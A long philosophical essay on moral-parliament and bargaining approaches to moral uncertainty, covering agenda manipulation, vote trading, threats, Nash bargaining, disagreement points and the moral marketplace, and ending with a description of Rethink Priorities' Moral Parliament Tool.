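This trick fails more easily than the one with the cycle. Delegates who looked ahead would realise that the seafood question was really a choice between linguine and curry, and the linguine would win. And if all twenty No Pork delegates voted for seafood to avoid the pie, the first vote would be tied.

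Later experiments suggest that agenda setters are quick to see such opportunities. Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) used payments to set the preferences of members of small legislatures, and could make those preferences common knowledge. The chairmen knew that members would repay favours, and manipulated the agenda accordingly. Although publishing votes is usually a safeguard, this manipulation was most profitable when everyone could see how each member had voted, because members could then hold one another to account.

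Relying on the participants to object may also be unwise. Plott and Merlob's *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* describes how a designer can steer a group towards her own preferences by choosing the subcommittees, chairpersons and voting rules. The groups in their experiments chose much as the theory predicted, and the participants thought the procedure was fair.

### One motion or several

A designer can also change the result by combining or separating questions. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny faces two unrelated choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism, which slightly favours killing the one and gives much more weight to reducing extinction risk. Her other 50% is in a common-sense theory that slightly favours helping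 the homeless and strongly opposes killing. Each cell gives the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the theories' gains over what they would get without a deal. If Jenny treats the two choices as one motion with four options, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk. This option is worth 9 to each theory and gives each its preferred outcome on the question that matters more to it.

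If Jenny puts the choices to the parliament separately, there is no way to trade a concession on one for a concession on the other. Each motion has two options and the theories rank them in opposite orders, so the solution is to toss a fair coin for each motion. The expected score is 0 on both theories, but there is a one-in-four chance that Jenny kills someone and then gives the money to the homeless, which both theories score at −9.

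Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds and count it against the Nash solution. The fundamental version of any decision includes every other decision a person will ever make. Nobody can work with that, so people have to consider smaller decisions, and there is no privileged way of dividing them up. A usable theory should therefore give the same answer for a wide range of divisions, which the Nash solution does not do.

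They think MEC does better, provided each theory treats the two issues as independent. It does on the scores in the table, since it recommends the 9–9 combination whether Jenny decides once or twice. But this relies on scores that already share a scale. If the designer rescales each theory from 0 to 1 within each motion, every disagreement becomes one between 0 and 1, and MEC can't choose between the options in either motion. So any version of MEC that rescales over the available options has the same problem.

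Newberry and Ord describe a dilemma about how much each motion should cover. If the parliament takes up narrow questions one at a time, it can't tell whether a theory should give way on an early question in exchange for a later one. It may then make a series of decisions that is worse on every theory than another available series. Combining more decisions in each motion reduces this problem, and a single motion covering a whole life removes it, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide on such a motion.

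The omnibus motion quickly produces too many options to manage. Kira has three possible dinners each night, which makes 2,187 possible menus for a week and about 206 trillion for a 30-day month. However, if all that matters is how often she eats each dish, the month has only 496 menus. Similar decisions are therefore fairly easy to combine. Decisions that are unlike each other, such as Jenny's, are harder to combine, but the theories may have the most to gain from making them jointly.

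Newberry and Ord recommend convening the parliament when it seems intuitively appropriate, for instance when the moral stakes are not trivial and the options are fairly well defined. This is sensible advice for Kira, but it does little to restrict a designer who knows which way of dividing the questions favours her preferred theory.

### Plans one can decide on now

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a bargaining theory modelled on a marketplace, in which each moral theory starts with a share of the person's resources and makes only deals that benefit it. They answer the problem of small worlds with a more definite rule, that a person's options are the plans she is capable of deciding on now. No one could settle on a complete plan for the rest of her life, unless she were about to die. But almost anyone could decide to let two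 die and reduce extinction risk, so Jenny should treat her two choices as one.

The rule justifies the size of a motion without regard to who benefits from that size. It would stop a designer from separating Jenny's choices just because she preferred the coin tosses. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open what being able to decide on a plan requires. This may not matter much for a person, whose limits are fairly narrow on any account.

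It matters much more when the parliament controls an automated system that can commit itself to very large plans. The rule, taken literally, then requires something close to the omnibus motion. Twenty yes-or-no choices can be combined into more than a million plans, and forty into about 1.1 trillion. A system might be able to adopt any one of these plans without being able to compare them all. If "able to decide" means able to adopt, the rule brings back the difficulty it was supposed to avoid. If the phrase means able to compare, the rule is workable, but its effect depends on how much computing time the designer allows.

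The designer of such a system also chooses how far ahead it plans and when it learns about later choices. She could keep two questions apart without breaking the rule by not telling the system about the second until it had settled the first. The rule therefore constrains someone who takes over a system with fixed abilities more than someone who is building one. For builders, a further rule would have to require them to justify the limits they put on the system's planning and information.

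Larger motions are not always fairer either. Suppose three theories with equal seats vote by majority on two measures, without making deals. The first measure is worth 5 to Theory 1, −1 to Theory 2 and −10 to Theory 3. The second is worth −1, 5 and −10 respectively. If the designer holds a separate vote on each measure, both fail by two thirds to one third. If she combines them, the package is worth 4 to each of the first two theories and −20 to the third, and it passes by the same margin.

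In Kaczmarek and colleagues' marketplace, Theory 3 could refuse any deal that left it worse off than no deal. It has no such protection in a parliament where the majority decides. A rule in favour of large motions therefore makes most sense when delegates have to bargain. A designer who adopts it while keeping majority voting may help majorities exploit minorities.

### Adding a hopeless option

An option can matter even when it has no chance of winning. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Abdullah runs a grant programme and receives four applications. The first is for cash transfers to poor communities, and the second is for leaflets promoting veganism. The third is for an attempt to eradicate a local disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals. The fourth is for a migraine study that would involve injecting rats with a huge number of randomly selected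 chemicals. Abdullah is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter or only humans do.

Suppose he divides his credence equally and rescales each theory so that its worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 1. The last two columns give the sum of the rescaled scores.

| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism | Sum without the fourth | Sum with the fourth |
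|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.857 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 1.4 | 1.829 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

Disease eradication wins easily when the rat experiments are left out, but adding them makes the cash transfers win. Neither theory favors the experiments, but including them stretches the all-species theory's scale from 10 points to 70. Its 5-point preference for disease eradication over the cash transfers therefore shrinks from half of the scale to a fourteenth. The humans-only theory's preference for the cash transfers is still a tenth of its own scale, and now outweighs the all-species theory's preference for disease eradication.

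The Nash solution changes in the same way if its disagreement point is the worst available score on each theory. Without the fourth application, the products of the gains are 0 for the cash transfers, 0 for the leaflets and 45 for disease eradication. Adding it changes these products to 600, 0 and 585.

The leaflets win if the fourth proposal instead scores 10 on the all-species theory and −100 on the humans-only theory, which makes it no better than the cash transfers on either. The rescaled sums are then 1 for the cash transfers, 1.909 for the leaflets and 1.491 for disease eradication. So a designer can make any of the three serious applications win, without changing them, by choosing which bad proposal to invite or by inviting none.

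Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it very plausible that Abdullah should choose as he would have if the rat researchers had never applied. They propose using only undominated options to set the scale or the disagreement point. The cash transfers dominate the rat experiments, so the worst relevant scores go back to 10 and 0. Disease eradication then wins under both methods, whether or not the rat researchers apply.

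This is a good rule, but it isn't hard to get around. If the rat experiments scored 10.1 on the humans-only theory, perhaps because they had a slightly better chance of curing migraine, they would rank first on that theory and no option would dominate them. The all-species scale would again run from −50 to 20, and the cash transfers would win by 1.847 to 1.820. The Nash products would again be 600 and 585. A designer who wanted this result would need an appalling proposal with one small attraction, which is only slightly harder to find than one with none.

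Simpler voting rules are less vulnerable. Under plurality or approval voting, the delegates would vote as they would have without the rat experiments. The weakness comes from using the available options to measure how much is at stake for each theory. A designer who measures the stakes another way, or not at all, can therefore let anyone apply.

### Who may add to the list

Leaving out a good option is simpler than adding a bad one. Without the linguine, Kira's delegates would choose the curry over the pie by 60 to 40, so a designer who wanted that result would not need to manipulate the order of the questions.

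The omission is hardest to notice when the motion's wording already excludes the compromise. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, floodwater threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and there is time to block only one shaft fully. As they present the two views, Peter Singer counts every animal equally, while Shelly Kagan counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking the giraffes' shaft therefore scores 10 on both views, while blocking the canaries' shaft scores 20 on Singer's and 5 on Kagan's.

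If the motion is limited to which shaft to block, the two delegates disagree, and a coin toss is worth 15 to Singer's delegate and 7.5 to Kagan's. If they block neither shaft, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. Kaczmarek and colleagues score this at 16 and 8, although their figures imply 18 and 9. With either pair of scores, both delegates prefer this outcome to the coin toss, but they can vote for it only if someone has listed it as an option.

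The value of such an option depends on the credences as well as the scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider two theories that each score their own favourite option 1, the other's favourite 0 and a compromise 0.7. The Nash solution selects the compromise whenever both credences are between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, the theory with the higher credence would expect more than 0.7 from a lottery weighted by credence, so it gains nothing from the compromise. A designer who leaves the compromise out does the most harm when the theories are about equally credible.

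Newberry and Ord let the delegates introduce new options while they negotiate. This limits the designer's control if the delegates are real people, or if someone other than the designer speaks for them. In an imaginary parliament, the delegates can only suggest what the person imagining them thinks of. If Kira has never heard of a restaurant that serves mushroom linguine, no delegate will propose it, although it might well suit all four theories better than the curry. The right to propose is more useful to her if she asks a friend what each delegate might suggest.

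Delegates who can propose options can propose bad ones for strategic reasons. The humans-only delegates in Abdullah's parliament prefer cash transfers to disease eradication, so under range normalisation they would gain by submitting the rat experiments themselves. The all-species delegates could respond with the proposal that scores −100 on the humans-only theory. With both on the list, disease eradication wins again, by 1.919 to 1.909 for the leaflets, and each side has a reason to look for something worse. Requiring delegates to vote honestly doesn't prevent this, because nobody has to misreport a score. The designer would need a separate rule, such as allowing delegates to propose only options they are prepared to vote for.

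Someone also has to decide when to stop accepting proposals. In the budget example, there is always another division that two of the three theories prefer to the current one, so under successive majority votes whoever proposes last has a large advantage. If the designer closes the list when she likes the winning proposal, she effectively chooses the outcome. She could announce the deadline in advance, but delegates would then hold their proposals back until the last minute. Drawing the closing time at random would remove that incentive and keep the designer from choosing the moment herself.

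## Vote trading and what happens without a deal

When the agenda has more than one motion, delegates can trade votes on one for votes on another. Bostrom expected such trades to let a weak theory's delegates win the issues they care about most.

Suppose a small bloc has 10 of 100 seats and a large bloc has 90. They disagree about ten motions, and proportional chances voting will decide each one. Winning the tenth motion is worth 100 points to the small bloc, and winning any of the other nine is worth 1. For the large bloc, the tenth is worth 5 and the others are worth 10 each. Without a trade, the small bloc has a 10% chance of winning each motion and expects 10.9 points, while the large bloc expects 85.5. The small bloc then offers its ten votes on each of the other nine motions in return for the large bloc's ninety votes on the tenth. This gives the small bloc 100 points and the large bloc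 90, so both accept.

At this rate, a bloc with a single seat would have to give up its vote on 99 minor motions to win one major one, which limits how often it can do so. The large bloc may also refuse to trade. If the tenth motion were worth 20 points to it, it would expect 99 points without a trade and only 90 with one. No trade would take place under majority rule, because the large bloc would win all ten motions anyway.

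In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) describes a person who would like to eat factory-farmed meat. She has 40% credence in a deontological view that condemns it and 60% in a consequentialist view that permits both meat and salad. Plant suggests that she might order the salad and, in return, do more charity work than the deontological view would otherwise have led her to do. He considers whether the stronger theory's representative could instead overrule the weaker one's and order the meat. He answers that the weaker theory is entitled to a share of the person's future time and money, so its representative could refuse to cooperate later. This reply works only if the stronger theory's representative will later need that cooperation, which cannot happen if the parliament meets only to decide one dinner.

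A designer could also let delegates save votes, so that a small bloc can concentrate its influence without finding a trading partner. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed such a system, called storable votes. In the example, each delegate would get ten votes to distribute over the ten motions. If a majority of the votes cast decides each motion and the large bloc spreads its 900 votes evenly, the small bloc can put all 100 of its votes on the tenth and win by 100 to 90. In laboratory experiments that Casella published with Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey in 2006, participants cast more votes on the decisions that mattered more to them, and their groups came close to the gains that theory predicted. But a large bloc that expected this could cast 101 votes on the tenth motion and still have 799 for the rest. This is a serious problem in an imaginary parliament, where one person works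 out what every delegate will do.

### Trades that leave everyone worse off

A trade between two blocs can harm a third. Suppose three theories have equal seats and vote by majority on six proposals, and each theory favours a different two. A proposal is worth 5 to the theory that favours it and −3 to each of the others, so without trades all six fail by two thirds to one third.

The delegates for Theories 1 and 2 now agree that each group will vote for one of the other's proposals. Both proposals pass, so Theories 1 and 2 each gain 5 and lose 3, and Theory 3 loses 6. The other two pairs have the same reason to trade.

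| Trades made | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 with 2 | 2 | 2 | −6 |
| 1 with 2, 1 with 3 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| All three pairs | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Each trade benefits both groups that make it, but after all three trades, every theory is worse off than if nobody had traded. The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams described this in 1973 as the paradox of vote trading. A group can't protect itself by refusing to trade. If Theory 1's delegates refused and the others went ahead, Theory 1 would lose 6 instead of 2.

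Proportional chances voting doesn't solve the problem. Each proposal would have a one-third chance of passing without trades and a two-thirds chance with them, so every theory's expected loss would double from 0.67 to 1.33. A single agreement that needs everyone's consent would help, since all three groups would rather reject the six proposals than pass them, but any group could block it.

### Threats

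Suppose a vaccination programme is worth 1,000 points to 99 delegates and 1 point to the remaining delegate. She favours it, but threatens to vote against it unless the others give her something on another motion. Under proportional chances voting, if she carried out the threat, she would lose a hundredth of a point and each of the others would lose 10, so they would concede up to 10 points each to stop her. They would concede up to 1,000 each if the programme needed unanimous support, but under majority rule they could ignore her because it would pass without her vote.

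Bostrom wanted to stipulate that delegates don't engage in blackmail, but said in a comment reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* that he had no full specification of the rule. The rule is hard to specify because ordinary vote trading also involves withholding votes. For example, a delegate who actually opposed a programme would be entitled to ask for something in return for supporting it.

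One possible rule is that, if talks fail, each delegate must vote for the option she likes best. A delegate who favours the programme then can't credibly threaten to vote against it, while a real opponent can still trade her vote. In an imaginary parliament, the designer can enforce this rule because she knows what each delegate prefers. On a committee, a member could pretend to oppose the programme to win concessions for supporting it.

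The ban on threats also needs a provision for indifferent delegates. In Kira's parliament, the No Pork delegates like the curry and the linguine equally, so the ban wouldn't stop them from threatening to vote for the curry unless nineteen Human Welfare delegates switched to the linguine. Suppose the designer adds that indifferent delegates must split their votes evenly if there is no deal. Human Welfare's expected score without a deal then rises from 8.2 to 8.4, and its delegates will gain from a deal only if nine or fewer of them have to switch. The No Pork delegates can therefore extract only nine votes instead of nineteen, and the apparent chance of pork after the deal is 31% rather than 21%.

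### A formula for the bargain

Instead of regulating the negotiations, a designer can replace them with a formula. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted version of the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Write *u*ᵢ(*a*) for theory *i*'s score for option *a*, *d*ᵢ for its score at the disagreement point, and *p*ᵢ for its credence. The parliament chooses the option that maximises

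(*u*₁(*a*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*a*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × … × (*u*ₙ(*a*) − *d*ₙ)^*p*ₙ

Each bracket is a theory's gain over the disagreement point, and the formula considers only options that leave no theory below that point. Multiplying the gains favours options that spread them evenly. If two theories have equal credence, gains of 4 and 4 beat gains of 2 and 6, although both pairs add to 8. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten multiplies every option's product by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of options unchanged, so the theories' scores don't have to be converted to a common scale.

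It also ignores clones of theories. Split a theory with credence *p* into two identical copies with credences *q* and *r*, where *q* + *r* = *p*. If the theory's gain from an option is *g*, so is each copy's, and

*g*^*q* × *g*^*r* = *g*^(*q* + *r*) = *g*^*p*.

Every option's product stays the same, so the same option wins. The proof assumes that splitting the theory doesn't change the disagreement point and that the formula includes the credences. If the formula left out the credences, the two copies would contribute *g* × *g*, and the theory would count twice.

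### When moving seats changes nothing

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example of a compromise has two theories and three options. Option A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option C scores 0 and 1, and option B scores 0.7 on both. Delegates may choose a lottery over the options, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst available score, which is 0. The formula picks B whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

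The product for B is 0.7 whatever the credences. If a lottery between A and B gives the first theory an expected score of *x*, it gives the second (7/3)(1 − *x*). With credence *p* in the first theory, the product is highest when *x* = *p*. But *x* can't be less than 0.7, the score the first theory gets from B alone. So if *p* is 0.7 or less, B alone is best among these lotteries. By the same reasoning, B alone is best among lotteries between B and C when *p* is at least 0.3.

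Raising the first theory's seats from 30 to 70 would therefore change nothing. Above 70, seats matter again. With 80 seats, the formula gives A a one-third chance and B two thirds, and with 90 seats it gives A two thirds and B one third.

The result depends on allowing lotteries. Without them, the delegates must choose one of the three options, and A and C each have a product of 0 because each gives one theory no gain. B then wins even if the first theory has 99% of the credence and B scores only 0.01 on both theories. A designer who bans lotteries while using the worst scores as the disagreement point lets even the theory with the least credence veto any option it ranks last.

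When there are only two options and the theories disagree about them, neither option is a compromise. Let *q* be the chance that the first theory's favourite is chosen, and *p* that theory's share of the seats. The two theories' gains are proportional to *q* and 1 − *q*, and *q*^*p* × (1 − *q*)^(1 − *p*) is highest when *q* = *p*. A theory with 60 of the 100 seats therefore gets a 60% chance, and each further seat adds one percentage point, as under proportional chances voting without deals. These chances don't depend on how much is at stake for either theory.

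Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case of this kind. A person can push George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, in front of a trolley to save two strangers. She has 10% credence in a theory that tells her to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. Under a lottery, she would push George one time in ten. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer an alternative, similar to Bostrom's pretended lottery, in which she takes the option with the highest chance of winning. George is then safe, but the outcome now depends only on which theory has a majority of the seats, so the theory that favours pushing could rise from 10% to 49% without any effect, while a further rise to 51% would lead to George's death.

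### What happens if there is no deal

All these results assumed particular disagreement points. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three main candidates:

- The worst available score on each theory. No single option need have all these scores, so this may describe something that could never happen.
- A lottery in which each theory's chance of choosing the outcome equals its credence.
- A default fixed independently of the theories' rankings, such as doing nothing, or doing whatever would be best if morality were set aside.

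The table applies them to options A, B and C. It assumes that doing nothing scores 0.6 on the first theory and 0 on the second. Each entry is the probability of choosing A, which scores highest on the first theory. The remaining probability goes to B, the compromise.

| Disagreement point | Credences 50–50 | Credences 60–40 | Credences 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst scores | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Lottery by credence | 0% | 12% | 64% |
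| Doing nothing | 33% | 47% | 73% |

With the lottery as the default, the range in which the compromise wins outright shrinks from 30–70% to about 44–56%. A theory with more credence than its rival already gets more from the lottery on average, so it gives up less in a deal. Choosing inaction as the default has an even larger effect. At equal credences, it gives the first theory the same result as 80 seats would with the worst scores as the default. The designer has in effect given that theory 30 extra seats, even though the official seat shares are still equal.

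None of the three is clearly the right choice. Inaction is an intuitive default, but it favours theories that prohibit harm without requiring people to help anyone. The lottery guarantees each theory what its seats would have won without a deal, but it is undefined when a theory has two favourites that the other theories don't regard as equally good, as No Pork does in Kira's case. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the question as open and would choose whichever disagreement point makes the resulting theory satisfactory overall. That is a reasonable method for a philosopher comparing theories, but a designer with a stake in the outcome could use it to choose the default according to who wins.

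The disagreement point also determines how well bargaining resists fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC) may require her to devote nearly all her time and money to them. If her only options are to do that or to carry on as before, and the disagreement point is the worst score on each theory, bargaining gives a theory with 1% credence a 1% chance of deciding what she does, however many insects there are.

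But suppose a breakdown would be much worse for the 99% theory. The two options differ by 1 point on each theory. If the delegates fail to agree, the 1% theory is no worse off than if it had lost, while the 99% theory falls *D* points below its own worse option. A condition derived by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt then implies that the 1% theory gets its way outright if *D* is greater than 99. Its delegates don't need to threaten anyone, because the designer has already chosen a default that is very bad for the 99% theory.

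### The moral marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a moral marketplace in which each theory's representative gets a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. If the representatives reach no deal, each spends their own share by default. When nobody can gain from a deal, the money is therefore split in proportion to the credences, which is how Kaczmarek and colleagues think a person torn between deworming pills and soup kitchens should give.

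Their main example of a successful deal is Procreation. Jane wants to give away her savings and divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility initiative, a contraception initiative or bed nets against malaria. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions she gives to each, the scores are

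- total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
- anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

The utilitarian representative does better by funding fertility than by buying bed nets, whatever the anti-natalist does with her half. The anti-natalist likewise does better by funding contraception. If both follow their own interest, their spending cancels out and both theories score 0, whereas both score 3 if they agree to buy bed nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called an Each-We Dilemma, in which each party does the best it can individually but they do worse collectively. With the equal split as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to spend everything on bed nets.

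A different default would change the outcome. If Jane's money went to fertility unless the representatives agreed otherwise, the utilitarian would already have 10 points, the most she could get. She would have no reason to make a deal, so all the money would go to fertility, even though each theory still had half the credence.

Bed nets also stop getting all the money once the credences are more than slightly unequal. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted Nash formula, which multiplies the gains without raising them to the credences, because credences already determine each representative's share of the money. On their scores, bed nets get everything only while neither theory has more than about 54.5% of the credence. If total utilitarianism has 80% and anti-natalism 20%, the default scores are 6 and −6. The deal includes no contraception, so the gains are 7*f* − 3 and 9 − 13*f*, where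 *f* is fertility's share of the money. Their product is highest when *f* is about 0.56, so Jane gives 56% to fertility and 44% to bed nets.

Now suppose the designer lists total utilitarianism as two identical theories with 40% each. The default stays the same because both copies would fund fertility, but the formula counts the utilitarian gain twice.

| How the 80–20 case is set up | Fertility | Bed nets |
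|---|---|---|
| Unweighted formula, anti-natalism listed twice | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Unweighted formula, each theory listed once | 56.0% | 44.0% |
| Unweighted formula, total utilitarianism listed twice | 60.4% | 39.6% |
| Weighted formula, any number of copies | 64.0% | 36.0% |

The unweighted formula therefore rewards clones, but a designer can gain only so much from them because neither side will accept a deal that is worse for it than the default. When only fertility and bed nets receive money, the utilitarian gains from the deal only if fertility gets more than 42.9%, and the anti-natalist gains only if fertility gets less than 69.2%. Extra copies can move fertility's share only within that range.

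Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the choice between the two formulas unimportant for their purposes, but it moves 8% of Jane's savings. The cloning problem is a good reason to prefer the weighted formula. The argument for the unweighted formula is that the weighted one uses the credences twice, first to divide the money and then to divide the gains from trade. A designer who found this unfair could keep the unweighted formula and merge identical theories before the bargaining starts, but she would have to decide when two theories are similar enough to merge.

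Very unequal shares leave less room for a deal. Plant imagines one theory with £1,000 and an opposing one with £1. He thinks the richer representative might rather let the other cancel out a tiny part of her spending than put all her money into a compromise. On Jane's scores, she would refuse to spend the whole £1,001 on bed nets, but a small deal would still benefit both. Under the unweighted formula, they would spend about £2.20 on nets and the rest on fertility.

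Sometimes a representative has nothing to offer in a trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who is saving for his dream car when a malaria charity asks for a donation. He mostly believes a common-sense view that permits him to keep the money, but has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give it away. The common-sense representative doesn't mind whether her share goes to the car or the charity, so Singer's representative has nothing to trade for it. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may donate everything or only Singer's share. They count this as an advantage over MEC, under which even a small credence in Singer's view can require him to give up the car.

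### When the bargain takes place

Delegates can also trade across possible futures. Suppose a person has equal credence in egoism and total utilitarianism, and thinks it equally likely that the resources available to future generations are modest or a thousand times larger. Her egoist delegates value a seat equally in both cases. For her utilitarian delegates, a seat is worth a thousand times more if the resources are larger.

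Both groups can gain by trading before she finds out whether the resources are vast or modest. If the disagreement point is 50 seats each, the Nash solution gives the utilitarian delegates about 75 of the 100 seats if the resources are vast and none if they are modest. The egoists' expected number of seats rises from 50 to about 62.5. The utilitarians gain about 25 seats when the resources are vast, which matters more to them than the 50 seats they give up when the resources are modest.

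She then learns that the resources are modest. Her credences haven't changed, but under the trade her utilitarian delegates have no seats. The writer Wei Dai asked whether someone in this position should act as if her theories had made such a deal, even though they never did. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* restates the argument and grants that a total utilitarian may have reasons to reject it.

The argument for honouring such deals is that both theories would have rated a policy of ignoring them as worse before the facts were known. The same reasoning supports trading votes on dinner and charity. But here the person never agreed to anything. If she honours the deal, she gives no weight to a theory she thinks is 50% likely, because of a negotiation she has only just imagined.

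It is also unclear when the imaginary negotiation should have taken place. The utilitarians have no seats if she dates it before she learned how large the resources were, and 50 if she dates it afterwards. She could also date it before she learned her own income or nationality, and each date might produce different trades. Someone who already knows the facts can choose the date that gives her favourite theory the most seats.

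A reasonable rule would be to honour only deals the parliament actually made before the news arrived. A donor who may inherit a fortune next year could decide now that one theory will control her giving if she inherits and another if she doesn't. Both theories might gain from this, and she could not adjust the terms after reading the will. The rule excludes some worthwhile trades, since nobody can convene a parliament before learning anything.

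Deals about future moral arguments are more troubling. Plant describes a philanthropist who has 40% credence in one theory and 60% in another, and who suspects that studying more philosophy would bring her to 50–50. He observes that the two theories' delegates would disagree about whether she should study, but he reverses their positions, since on his figures the 60% theory would lose seats. And if she expects to end up at 50–50, she should arguably move there now. But even if her credences were as likely to rise as to fall, no delegate would have a reason to favour study, because each is certain of its own theory. Plant suggests adding undecided delegates who could be persuaded. A simpler safeguard is to forbid deals that fix the seats against future changes in her credences. Otherwise, delegates who disliked the risk of losing seats might all agree that she should ignore new arguments.

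### What people regard as a good compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's judgements fit the Nash formula or a simple sum of the scores. They asked American adults to imagine a health department choosing between three proposals, each with different benefits for three groups of equal size, and to pick the "best compromise". Depending on the scenario, the benefit was shorter waits, less travel, longer lives or cheaper visits.

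In one set of scenarios, each group's benefit was 1, 51 or 101. One proposal might give the three groups 1, 101 and 101, and another 51 each. The first has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the second has the higher product, 132,651 against 10,201. Moore and colleagues collected 216 responses to scenarios like this under each of four conditions. When participants saw only the numbers, 116 chose the proposal with the highest product and 37 the one with the highest sum. In the three conditions with charts, between 145 and 165 chose the highest product and between 24 and 38 the highest sum. One chart represented each proposal's sum as an area, so charts that favoured products can't alone explain the preference for them.

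Participants also preferred the Nash option to the one that was best for the worst-off group. The responses without charts are weaker evidence, because many participants may have found the bare numbers hard to follow. When the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses without charts selected it, compared with about 44 expected from guessing.

The study supports the Nash formula as a model of fair compromise between groups of people, but it is weaker evidence about compromise between moral theories. A person may think it unfair for one group of patients to get almost nothing, without thinking that a theory she probably shouldn't believe has the same claim to a share. Moore and colleagues note that the formal mechanisms are the same when one person weighs conflicting values, though the assumptions behind them may not be. The word "compromise" in the question may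 also have encouraged people to choose even distributions.

The experiment also fixed the disagreement point by measuring benefits as gains from zero. If failure to agree would have left each group at minus 100 points instead, the gains in the example would be 101, 201 and 201 under the first proposal and 151 each under the other, and the first would have the higher product. So someone who accepts the formula because it matches people's intuitions still has to decide what happens without a deal.

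How often the sum and the product lead to different proposals depends on the scores. When Moore and colleagues drew the benefits at random between 1 and 101, the two formulas gave different results in about 17% of cases. In three existing collections of moral judgements and dilemmas, the results differed in at most 1.5% of cases.

### Is bargaining better than MEC?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt softened their tentative verdict against bargaining when they published their paper in 2024. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote them as concluding that bargaining is not obviously superior to MEC, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

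One of their two main objections concerns risk. Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, so the formula penalises options that are good on one theory and poor on another. If two theories have equal credence and the disagreement point is 0 on both, an option with an expected score of 1.5 on each theory has a product of 1.5, while an option with expected scores of 2 and 1 has a product of about 1.41. MEC is indifferent between them if the scores share a scale. But the formula depends only on each theory's expected score, so it lets a donor torn between two causes give the whole budget to one, chosen by a weighted coin flip, instead of splitting it.

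Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that their version need not recommend lotteries, since the person can take the option with the highest chance. This solves the problem for George on the trolley track, where the credences are 90–10. It is less attractive at 51–49, because with two opposed options the person would follow their favourite theory whatever the stakes. The marketplace works better when the resource is money, because it starts from an actual division of the budget. The representatives have no reason to replace that division with a gamble that has the same expected scores, since neither would benefit.

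The other objection, the problem of small worlds, is that the Nash solution depends on how a person divides up her decisions. Plant thinks this only shows that decisions are complicated in practice, since planning a life is difficult even for someone with no moral doubts. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone choose a simplification. Kaczmarek and colleagues' rule about the plans a person can decide on now is more helpful. They add that versions of MEC that normalise scores face the same problem.

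Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that fanaticism is the most likely reason to prefer bargaining to MEC. Plant compares two choices. In the first, a person can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In the second, she can save one life or convert someone to a religion that she thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and on which a conversion is worth a billion lives. Plant thinks it is a mistake to choose the conversion, but not to take the gamble on saving a billion lives. MEC treats the two choices alike and rates both the gamble and the conversion a thousand times better than saving one life. In the marketplace, the religion's representative gets a millionth of the person's resources.

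Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that fanaticism is clearly objectionable or reasonably avoidable, but anyone who shares Plant's reaction to it has a good reason to prefer the marketplace for charitable giving. The case for the marketplace is weaker when the resources can't be divided. The choice to pull a lever, for example, can't be split among the representatives, so they have to hold tickets in a lottery for who decides, and the person has to consider whether she would abide by the result.

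## Parliaments that have been built, for donors and for AI agents

The moral marketplace is one of eight methods for combining delegates' views in the Moral Parliament Tool, a website made by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Donors can use the tool to seat delegates and see how they would divide a budget among charitable projects. Each delegate represents a worldview, which is a moral theory, or something like one, together with an attitude to risk. The user decides how many delegates each worldview gets, normally in proportion to her credence in it, and then picks a method.

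### How a worldview scores a project

The tool calculates how much each delegate values a project. It describes each worldview by the weights, usually from 0 to 1, that the worldview gives to different things. Its Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, gives weight to justice but not to pleasure and pain, and is highly risk-averse. Each project has matching numbers that show where its benefits go. For each dimension, such as the age of the beneficiaries, the tool multiplies the project's shares by the worldview's weights and adds up the products. It then multiplies the totals for all the dimensions by one another and by the size of the project's effects.

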